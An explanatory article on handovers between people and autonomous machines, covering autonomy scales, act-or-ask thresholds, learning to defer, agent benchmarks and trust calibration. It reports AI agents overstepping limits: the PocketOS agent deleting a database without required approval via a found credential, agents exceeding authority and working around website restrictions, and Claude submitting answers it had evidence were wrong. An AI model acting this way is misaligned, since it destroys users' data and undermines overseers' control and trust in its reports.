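# Passing control between people and autonomous machines: when to hand over, what to trust, and what a person must see to catch errors

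## What does it mean for initiative to pass between a person and a machine?

When a person and a partly autonomous machine work on one task, the right to decide and act moves between them, as it does between pilots and autopilots or drivers and cars. The newest such machines are AI agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a file editor or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to tidy up an old database. The agent lists the tables, moves some data, and finds a table that no program seems to use. Before running a command that would permanently delete the table, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for approval before a single action. The developer looks at the table and types the command by hand.

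Initiative is the role of deciding what happens next and starting it. It passed from the agent to the developer when the prompt appeared. Control is the power to carry out actions on the task at a given moment, and it passed to the developer when they typed the command. If the developer had clicked "approve" instead, initiative would have gone to the developer and back while control stayed with the agent. A handover is a transfer of control in either direction. Authority is the right to decide who has control and to overrule the other party, and the developer kept it throughout. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result, and it may lie with someone else, such as the developer's employer.

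In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, had control over the company's database but no authority to delete it. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. During a routine task, the agent chose "entirely on its own initiative" to delete the database without asking for confirmation, although its safety rules required explicit approval for destructive commands. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent had found a token (a stored credential) on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's interface ran the deletion at once, as it would have for any authenticated request.

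It was harder to determine who was responsible. Crane blamed "systemic failures" across the industry, while Railway changed its interface so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the backups among the losses, but according to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway recovered the data.

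The opposite split, in which a person has responsibility but hardly any control, is much older. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which automation left operators with very high responsibility and very little to do.

### Who starts the transfer, and who receives control

Either party can start a transfer and either can end up in control, which gives four cases. Three of them appear in an early NASA project that Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (1997) described in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*. Their robot worked on a simulated space station, doing jobs such as loading a light. In semi-autonomous mode, the software prompted the user before each basic action to choose whether the person or the robot should carry it out. If the user chose "human takes over", the user both started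 the transfer and received control, as a driver does by gripping the wheel. If the user chose "robot takes over", the user started the transfer and the machine received control, as happens when a developer gives an agent a task.

The machine can also start a transfer to the person. In the NASA design, the robot was to work alone until it reached a step meant for a human or something looked abnormal, then inform the human and wait safely. A car on a highway can't wait as long for a person to respond. It gives a takeover request, a signal that the person must take control. The time budget runs from that signal to the moment the person must be in control. The fallback is what the machine does to stay safe if nobody takes over.

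In the remaining case, the machine starts the transfer and receives control itself. With automatic emergency braking, the car brakes before the driver has moved a foot to the pedal. The driver accepted this beforehand by driving with the system switched on. The PocketOS agent similarly widened its own control by picking up a credential, but nobody had agreed to that.

Initiative passes between people and AI agents far more often than control does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%); in 11% of cases it stopped to ask for approval or confirmation. After most such stops, the person decides and the agent carries on. People interrupted mainly to supply missing context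 or corrections (32%). Only about one interruption in seven came from someone who had enough help to go on alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. An AI model classified the reasons, so the percentages are rough.

### Trading control, sharing it, and keeping track

All these cases assume traded control, in which only one party has control at a time. In shared control, both parties act at once and some mechanism combines their inputs. Examples are a lane-keeping system that adjusts the steering while the driver's hands stay on the wheel, and a robot arm that a person guides while software keeps it away from obstacles. Shared control can turn into traded control, because a driver who steers hard enough against the lane-keeping system usually takes control from it. The discussion of smooth handovers covers how designers blend the two inputs.

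Whoever takes control needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. For the supervisor of a machine, much of this is awareness of the machine state, which covers what the machine is doing, in which mode, toward which goal, on what information, and what it will do next. The supervisor of an AI agent learns most of this from the trace, the record of steps, tool calls and commentary that the agent's software displays. A supervisor who has lost the awareness or the skill needed to step in is out of the loop. One sign of this is a low detection rate, meaning that the supervisor notices only a small share of the machine's errors.

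People can lose track of what a machine is doing without trusting it more than before. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behavior of letting the machine's action or advice stand, whether from confidence, habit or lack of time. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the case at hand.

The machine can also lose track of the situation. Kortenkamp and colleagues saw the main danger of traded control when the person hands control back, because the robot lacks information about what the person has changed. In their worked example, the user moves the wrong arm by mistake and picks up a fire extinguisher. The robot can continue safely only because its software checks the other arm first.

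### Adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative

Two research traditions study these transfers. Adjustable autonomy, which comes mostly from robotics, treats the machine's freedom as a setting that either the person or the robot may change during the task. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) cites Dorais, who defines it in terms of "dynamically varying levels of independence, intelligence and control". Research on mixed-initiative interaction began in a different community and focuses more on who acts next. In Allen's work, which Johnson and colleagues take as the model, the system reasons about which party should start which action, so that each contributes what it does best.

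In practice the two overlap considerably. The NASA group presented its robot as a mixed-initiative problem, then built an adjustable setting with three positions: autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely operated. The subject became part of the AI safety research agenda in 2015, when Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark identified how to design transitions between automated and human control as a research problem.

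### What the scales of autonomy measure

The oldest well-known scale for dividing control between a person and a computer comes from work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed ten levels at a time when people tended to think of a system as either automated or not. In the wording that later became standard, the computer offers no help at level 1. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts without asking. It always informs the person at level 7, does so only on request at level 8 and at its own discretion at level 9, and does not inform them at level 10.

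The scale therefore measures who chooses the action and, toward the top, how much the person is told about it. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal for handovers. A permission prompt is level 5, so the machine does not act if a distracted person fails to respond, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the single scale of automation levels into four, one for each stage of a task (acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding, and acting). A single level could not describe a coding agent that reads a whole codebase freely but needs approval for every command, because its automation is high in the first two stages and middling in the last.

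The driving levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body, run from 0 to 5 and describe which parts of the driving task the car performs and who is the fallback. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise all the time. At level 3 the car drives itself under stated conditions, and the person need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request. At level 4 the car still drives itself only under limited conditions, but it must be able to reach a safe state without help. Level 5 removes the limits on conditions. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) applies the idea to agents in general, and its level 3 agent decides when to transfer control back to a human.

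*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the most detailed scale for AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's role.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request; carries out its own proposals only after approval | Has control of the work throughout |
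| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan; can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work; asks for expertise and preferences | Pauses the agent and requests changes; may have no way to take control directly |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Approves, rejects or supplies credentials |
| 5. Observer | Makes all the decisions | Reads the logs; has only an emergency off-switch |

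The right-hand column shows that a direct handover to the person may already be impossible at level 3, so the person may not always be able to reduce the machine's autonomy.

Feng and colleagues insist that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, and a calculator program that runs unwatched in the background has high autonomy. Usage data give this some support. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase did not jump with each new model, as it would have if capability alone were driving it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which differences between developers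 explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they reported granting, while differences between activities such as testing or planning explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation remained unexplained.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose for their scale fits this view less well. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human help round by round until the agent passes a set threshold. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. A weak agent built to run unattended would fail alone and get a low level, so the test would partly measure capability.

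The role labels are also confusing. Wu and colleagues tried the five roles in a pilot and dropped them because participants found them difficult and slow to interpret. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, describes another scale in which "consultant" and "collaborator" refer to the AI instead of the user.

### The case against levels, and what remains of them

Johnson and colleagues object to rating autonomy by levels at all. "Autonomy", they point out, has two senses, self-sufficiency (being able to do something unaided) and self-directedness (being free to do it without outside constraint). A robot may be able to navigate unaided in an office and nowhere else, and its owner may or may not let it. Scales tend to cover only one sense, or blur the two, and then treat the job as a matter of assigning tasks to either the person or the machine. That hides how the two depend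 on each other while both are working. If a person needs to know a robot's status, the robot must be able to report it. If the person can help with navigation, the navigation software must be able to accept the help. A level number doesn't record these requirements, and two machines at the same level can differ completely in how they meet them. Later work by the same group sums up the requirements as observability, predictability and directability.

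Shneiderman (2020) objects instead that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other, whereas a designer can aim for high levels of both. Researchers in the field that produced the scales have also raised doubts. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal special issue that opens with David Kaber questioning the assumptions behind them.

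One answer to the critics is that the 1978 report did not intend its levels as guidance for system design, as *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes. The stronger answer is that levels are good for assigning duties. Drivers, insurers and courts need to know whether the person had to be watching the road, and the difference between SAE levels 2 and 3 settles whether the design required it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as a reference point for regulation. It also adopts the five user roles for agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter governance at the higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) goes further and derives its five levels from who holds which kind of authority. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue certificates capping an agent's level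 for a given set of tools and environment. A developer who added a tool would have to renew the certificate.

This reply seems right about duties, but it doesn't answer the objection about design. A level can require the developer to approve deletions without specifying what the developer must see to approve them sensibly. A level also doesn't limit the machine's power by itself. The PocketOS agent's rules required a person to approve every destructive command, but the token let the command run without that approval. Railway's remedies limit that power directly. Deletions through its interface now wait 48 hours, and the company's own agent stages destructive operations for a user to review before they take effect.

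## When should a machine act, ask or hand over the decision?

A machine's level of autonomy determines in advance which actions need a person's approval. Within those limits, the machine must still choose in each case whether to act, ask or do nothing. The usual method, from decision theory, is to estimate what each option is worth on average and choose the best one. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this method to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings mentioned in it.

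### Two thresholds

When the user opened a message, LookOut's text classifier estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

Suppose for now that asking is impossible. Acting is worth, on average, p times its value when the user wants the service, plus (1 − p) times its value when the user doesn't. Doing nothing has an expected value of the same form. Drawn against p, each is a straight line, and the two lines cross at a threshold p*:

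p* = harm of a wrong action ÷ (harm of a wrong action + gain from a right action)

The machine should act if p, the probability that the action is right, is above the threshold p*, and do nothing if p is below it. If a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right action does good, both compared with doing nothing, p* is 0.9.

Asking adds a third line, usually flatter than the line for acting. A needless question annoys the user less than a needless appointment, but asking about a wanted appointment is worth a little less than making it. Asking therefore tends to be the best option in the middle of the range, which gives one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. If the drawbacks of asking are too large, it is never the best option and p* is the only threshold.

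The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm to a user who is concentrating on something else, so the machine needs to be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the machine does nothing, so it can act when it is less sure. LookOut let users set how much these harms and losses counted, or set the two thresholds directly. It could also do part of the job. When a message didn't point to a particular day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the machine is uncertain.

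### What a fallible checker does to the rule

Horvitz's p is the probability that the user wants the service. For an agent that already has a task, the probability that its proposed action is right is more useful, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a right action is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −100, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking subtracts 2 for the time and interruption. Suppose also that the person always approves right actions.

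Acting is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100, which is positive only if p is above 0.91. If the person catches every wrong action, asking is worth 10p − 2, because only the right actions go ahead. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.20 and better than acting when p is below 0.98, so the agent should ask whenever p is between those values. Even an agent that is wrong three times in four should ask, because a perfect checker stops all its errors and asking subtracts only 2.

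Now let the person catch only a share d of the wrong actions, so that d is the detection rate. The errors that slip through cost 100 each, and asking is worth

10p − 100(1 − p)(1 − d) − 2

This beats acting when p is below 1 − 0.02/d, and beats doing nothing when p is above (102 − 100d)/(110 − 100d).

| Share of wrong actions caught (d) | Asking is best when p lies between |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 and 0.98 |
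| 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.98 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 and 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 and 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 and 0.93 |
| 0.22 or less | never |

The upper threshold hardly moves, but the lower one rises steeply, tripling when the checker misses just one error in ten. This is because an unreliable agent proposes so many wrong actions that even a few misses cancel the gain.

The figure of 0.22 comes from the point where asking has its best chance, which is where acting and doing nothing are equally good. That happens at p = 10/11, where both are worth 0. Asking is worth 100d/11 − 2 there, which is positive only if d exceeds 0.22. More generally, if a right action gains b, a wrong one costs c and a question costs k, asking can be the best option only if

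d > k(1/b + 1/c)

Higher stakes hardly affect the standard that the checker must meet. If the penalty for a wrong action were a million instead of 100, the minimum d would fall slightly, to 0.20, although the agent would then need to be almost certain before asking a mediocre checker. The penalty for asking matters much more. If it were 5 instead of 2, the minimum d would be 0.55, and above about 9.1 even a perfect checker wouldn't be worth asking.

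Frequent permission prompts can make both numbers worse. Each prompt interrupts, and a person who has approved forty in a row may look less closely at the next. The discussion of why people miss a machine's errors gives measured detection rates. Questions also become more disruptive when several machines need the same person's attention. The example also favors asking by assuming that the person never blocks a right action and always answers in time.

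### Learning which cases to hand over

Someone who is poor at spotting a machine's errors may still be good at the job. The machine can then hand over the whole decision to that person instead of asking for approval, and it needs a way to select which decisions to hand over.

The simplest method is to hand a person the cases the machine is unsure about. Machine-learning researchers have studied this for decades as rejection learning. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) explains that rejection learning assigns a constant penalty to handing over a case. A constant penalty ignores that people are better at some cases than others. Suppose a model reads 70% of chest scans and 80% of knee scans correctly, while a radiologist reads 60% of the chest scans and 95% of the knee scans correctly. The radiologist should get the knee scans, but a rule based on the model's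 confidence would hand over the chest scans first and make the results worse.

Learning to defer includes the expert's own decisions in the training data, so the system can take the expert's record into account. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a classifier that predicts the answer together with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The system's loss is the classifier's error on cases it keeps and the expert's error on cases it defers. Training the two together lets the classifier concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly.

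Optimizing this loss directly is hard, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smoother one. They added "defer" to the list of possible answers, and training raises the score of "defer" only on cases that the expert got right. They proved that minimizing the smoother loss leads to the same rule as minimizing the original. An expert may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as how a patient looks in person. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out that the expert may therefore outperform even the best possible classifier.

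The method needs expert decisions, which are expensive, so *Sample Efficient Learning* looks for examples that reveal the expert's weak spots with as few decisions as possible. The learned rule also fits only one expert, so it can become wrong when staff change. Researchers are still working on how to choose among several experts, for example in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026).

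A classifier faces this choice once per case, but an AI agent faces it repeatedly during a task. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents by defining a missed-support error, which occurs when an agent acts alone although help would have materially improved its output. The paper then looks for the policy that asks least often while keeping such errors below a chosen share of the cases where help would have mattered. The best policy asks whenever the probability that help would improve the output is above a threshold. The agent's uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask, because the person may know no more than the agent. In the worked example, the probability that asking prevents an error is d(1 − p), and asking is better than acting when this exceeds 0.02.

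An agent can find out whether help is useful only by asking for it. Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that also asks in a small random share of the cases below the threshold and uses the results to adjust the threshold. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics. With the algorithm, the model asked far less often than when it decided for itself, and it missed no more of the cases where help would have been useful. Some of the help came from software tools, so the result is only partly about asking people.

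All these rules depend on a good estimate of the agent's chance of being right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies an agent that can pass its work to a stronger model partway through an answer. At the last step, the agent should do so if its own chance of success is below q − γ/L, where q is the helper's reliability, γ the penalty for passing the work on and L the loss from an error. If the helper is right 95% of the time and the penalty is a fiftieth of the loss, the threshold is 0.93. Shaikh proves that the harm from using an imperfect estimate is bounded by an amount that depends on how well calibrated the estimate is. Refining the threshold doesn't help an agent that is confidently wrong, because its estimate never falls low enough for it to ask for help. A first test on two small coding models confirmed two of Shaikh's three predictions.

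### When the person does not answer

An agent that asks its user for a decision may get no reply. A research group at the University of Southern California met this problem around 2000 with Electric Elves, a system that gave each member a software agent named Friday to reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the early version failed. Friday learned from examples which decisions to leave to its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The group added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. One agent then cancelled the weekly research meeting because the time had run out, and another delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

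When a machine hands a decision to a person and cannot take it back, nobody makes the decision if that person is away. The time limit fixed this by returning the decision to Friday, but Friday had handed it over because it made such decisions badly.

The solution is a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of transfers and delaying actions that the agent plans in advance. Mostly initiative is transferred, since Friday carries out the decision whoever makes it. H means that the human has control of the decision, A means that the agent decides, and D is an action that gives more time for the decision, such as moving the meeting by 15 minutes. H(5)A is the faulty rule with the five-minute limit. HDA means that Friday asks, postpones the meeting if no reply comes, and decides if there is still no reply.

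To compare strategies, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is by any given moment, what waiting costs the others, and what a delay costs and gains. The value of a strategy is the quality of the eventual decision minus the costs of waiting and delay, averaged over the possible reply times. Scerri and colleagues calculated the following values, in arbitrary units:

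| Situation | Friday decides alone | Ask and wait forever | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | about −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses are enormous because the loss from waiting is assumed to grow exponentially, so only the ranking of the options matters. Waiting forever is always the worst option. Asking first helps a lot when the user is nearby, but doesn't help with a large meeting when the user is away. A delay barely helps when the user is in the office, because they reply in about five minutes anyway, and it does harm when the user is away, because they are unlikely to reply even with the extra time.

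The agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's better judgment. If the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate and a reply stays equally likely from one moment to the next, the agent should keep waiting indefinitely. A permission prompt with no time limit is therefore reasonable for a coding agent whose work nobody urgently needs. A delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more expected harm from waiting than it causes itself, and no fixed number of delays is right for every task.

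Friday used a planning method called a Markov decision process, which plans ahead for possible replies and for getting no reply. It would now choose one long delay over many short ones, and its settings ruled out a fourth delay of the same meeting. Users could also add fixed rules, such as a ban on moving meetings to lunchtime. The system monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users between June and December 2000. After the group introduced the planner, none of the earlier blunders recurred. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the developers were among the users and had no comparison group.

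In simulations with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. A single transfer was usually enough when waiting did little harm. When waiting was very harmful, the machine typically did best to give the best decision-maker a brief chance to decide, then act itself.

### How well current agents judge when to ask

An AI agent rarely calculates any of this explicitly. It asks when its training and instructions lead it to, and several benchmarks from 2026 measure how well that works.

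Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (April 2026) built *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by removing or garbling information in 300 software engineering and database querying tasks. Each task has three to five of these "blockers", which the agent can't resolve by searching or guessing. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, a language model that supplies the missing information only if the question targets a blocker.

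The benchmark's main measure is Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The results for database tasks were as follows, where an agent passes if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

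| Model | Passes with all information | Passes when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

The drop was larger on software tasks, where pass rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The pass rates understate the agents' judgment, because an agent that misses one blocker fails the whole task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers will find all four in about 14% of attempts.

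The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed missing information and proceeded on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes noticed a problem and went ahead anyway. In 8 of 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, although it could have asked a question.

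Asking all the questions at the start would not have solved this, because most of the gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and couldn't explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. Each question that addressed a blocker earned 0.3 points, each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1, and a final bonus depended on the share of blockers found. These rewards set a threshold like Horvitz's. Even without the bonus, a question is worth asking if it has more than a one-in-four chance of addressing a blocker. Precision, recall and pass rate all rose on 30 unseen tasks in each field. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

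Newer models do much better. In December 2026 the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page had Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and Grok 4.7 at 76.0, too close to separate. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.0. These scores appear to be pass rates, since GPT-5.4's 9.7 is close to its overall pass rate in the paper (9%) and far from its Ask-F1 (34%). Part of the rise must come from changes in the testing, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 in the ranking but scored 24 in the paper. But the best models still pass about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6 in the same ranking. They must find most of the blockers to do that. They may also be asking too many questions, since pass rates don't measure how many were unnecessary.

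The same models ask much less in other settings. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, where most of these omissions occur, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model exceeded 5%. Of all the models' questions, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. One possible reason the models ask more in HiL-Bench is that they are told a knowledgeable person is available and instructed to ask when stuck.

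Answers can also mislead. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task, and those cases scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the other cases in which the model asked a question. On the same tasks, four models did better when they asked and five did worse. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, reports a preliminary trial of only ten tasks. Its agent, based on GPT-5 mini, had a tool for asking the user but tended to make assumptions instead when critical resources were unavailable.

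### Asking for permission

An agent may know every fact and still lack permission to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model must act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, for example, the instruction is to clean up a downloads folder, and the proposed action is to move a file to the trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

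Under Horvitz's rule, a machine should ask more readily when a mistake would be more harmful or harder to reverse. The ten models followed this unevenly. The share of trials in which a model acted fell by 17 to 63 percentage points when the action was made irreversible, and by 0 to 65 points when the stakes were raised. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model, yet it acted just as often at higher stakes in every pair that varied them. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, and the annotators were three students who often disagreed.

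The most important finding is that every model asked less often when it had to act than when it judged a proposed action. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios again as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. The agents could always ask, but the tasks never mentioned permission and didn't show the proposed action, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, a model's answers about whether it would check with the user can overstate how often it will.

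Explicit rules helped a great deal. When a written policy settled the answer, three of the models made the right decision 97.3% to 100% of the time, averaged across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. Writing down which actions need approval is therefore worthwhile, but these were short, artificial cases in which following the rule did not keep the agent from finishing a task.

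Agents do worse under ordinary pressure. Pochampally describes another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, with 286 tasks based on real cases of agents exceeding their authority. The agents tested exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and less often when they had asked the user first. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

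## What justifies relying on a machine, and how does trust go wrong?

However well a machine decides when to ask a person, the person must still decide when to accept its actions without checking them. Accepting an action unchecked is justified when the expected result is better than it would be if the person checked the action or did the job by hand. People rarely make this comparison case by case. They usually go by how much they trust the machine, and that trust may not fit the machine or the task.

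### What trust rests on

The standard account is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which combines research on trust between people and trust in machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". By this definition, people need trust only when they are unsure of the outcome and have something to lose.

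On this account, trust has three bases: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its past record. A driver who has watched a lane-keeping system hold the lane on a hundred trips trusts it on this basis. Process is how the machine works. A driver who knows the system follows painted lines can expect trouble where the paint is worn, even without having seen the system fail there. Purpose is why the designers built the machine, and whether the present use falls within their intent. If they built the system for highways, a hundred good highway trips are weak grounds for using it on a mountain road.

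Trust is more stable when it rests on several of these than on one. A driver who knows only the car's record can't tell whether a sudden swerve was a freak event or a sign of worse to come. Lee and See also found that people don't always start from the record. In an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, operators who had read a description of the machine's purpose first trusted it on something like faith and considered its predictability only later. Someone who installs a coding agent after reading its product page is in a similar position.

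### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 95% of test-writing tasks, 85% of bug fixes and 60% of database migrations. A developer's trust is poorly calibrated if they expect 95% success on migrations, which is overtrust, or 60% success on test-writing, which is distrust.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A developer who expects 80%, 78% and 75% on these tasks has the order right, but their trust varies by only 5 points while the agent's capability varies by 35. Their average is close to the agent's true average of 80%, so they would look well calibrated on a questionnaire about overall trust.

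Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A single figure of 80% for "the agent" has no functional specificity because it covers every task. Trust has temporal specificity when it changes as the agent does, such as falling after an update makes the agent worse at migrations.

People find it hard to judge a machine separately on each task. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated assistant for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted it to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, then estimated the assistant's chance of being right on the next one. A final estimate 10 points higher on one task went with a first estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the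 next. Biswas and colleagues count any such carryover as irrational. That seems too strict, because good work on one task is some evidence of general quality, though in this experiment that evidence was misleading.

Trust also changed too slowly. By Bayes' rule, the standard for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, an estimate m should move after the t-th outcome by

(f − m) ÷ (n + t)

where f is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, and n is the number of earlier trials that the person's starting belief is worth. Someone who starts at 80%, with a belief worth five trials, should drop by 0.8/6, or about 13 points, after one error. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required.

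People may not learn how much to trust a machine if they get no feedback on its accuracy. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by a skin cancer classifier without telling them the correct diagnoses. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. It did improve, for judgments of single cases, among people who had learned beforehand that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction. Showing people examples of confident and unconfident predictions had no reliable effect. In Lee and See's terms, learning about the classifier's process helped more than seeing its performance without feedback.

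### Misuse, disuse and reliance without trust

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation when that isn't justified, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

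Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse, but trust alone doesn't determine whether people use a machine. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. People may also rely on a machine without trusting it. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers need more time or code that is easier to check, and lowering their trust would not help. Complacency and automation bias, the lapses of attention and judgment behind much misuse, are covered in the discussion of why people miss a machine's errors.

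### Trust in the machine against confidence in oneself

A person who declines to use a machine usually has to do the job alone, so the choice also depends on confidence in one's own skill. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this with a simulated plant that pasteurized orange juice. Participants could switch parts of the plant between manual and automatic control at any time. The experimenters introduced faults and repeatedly asked participants to rate their trust. In the 1992 experiment, trust fell when a pump developed a fault and recovered only gradually. The 1994 experiment also asked for ratings of self-confidence. People generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and manual control otherwise, although individuals also tended to favor one mode or the other.

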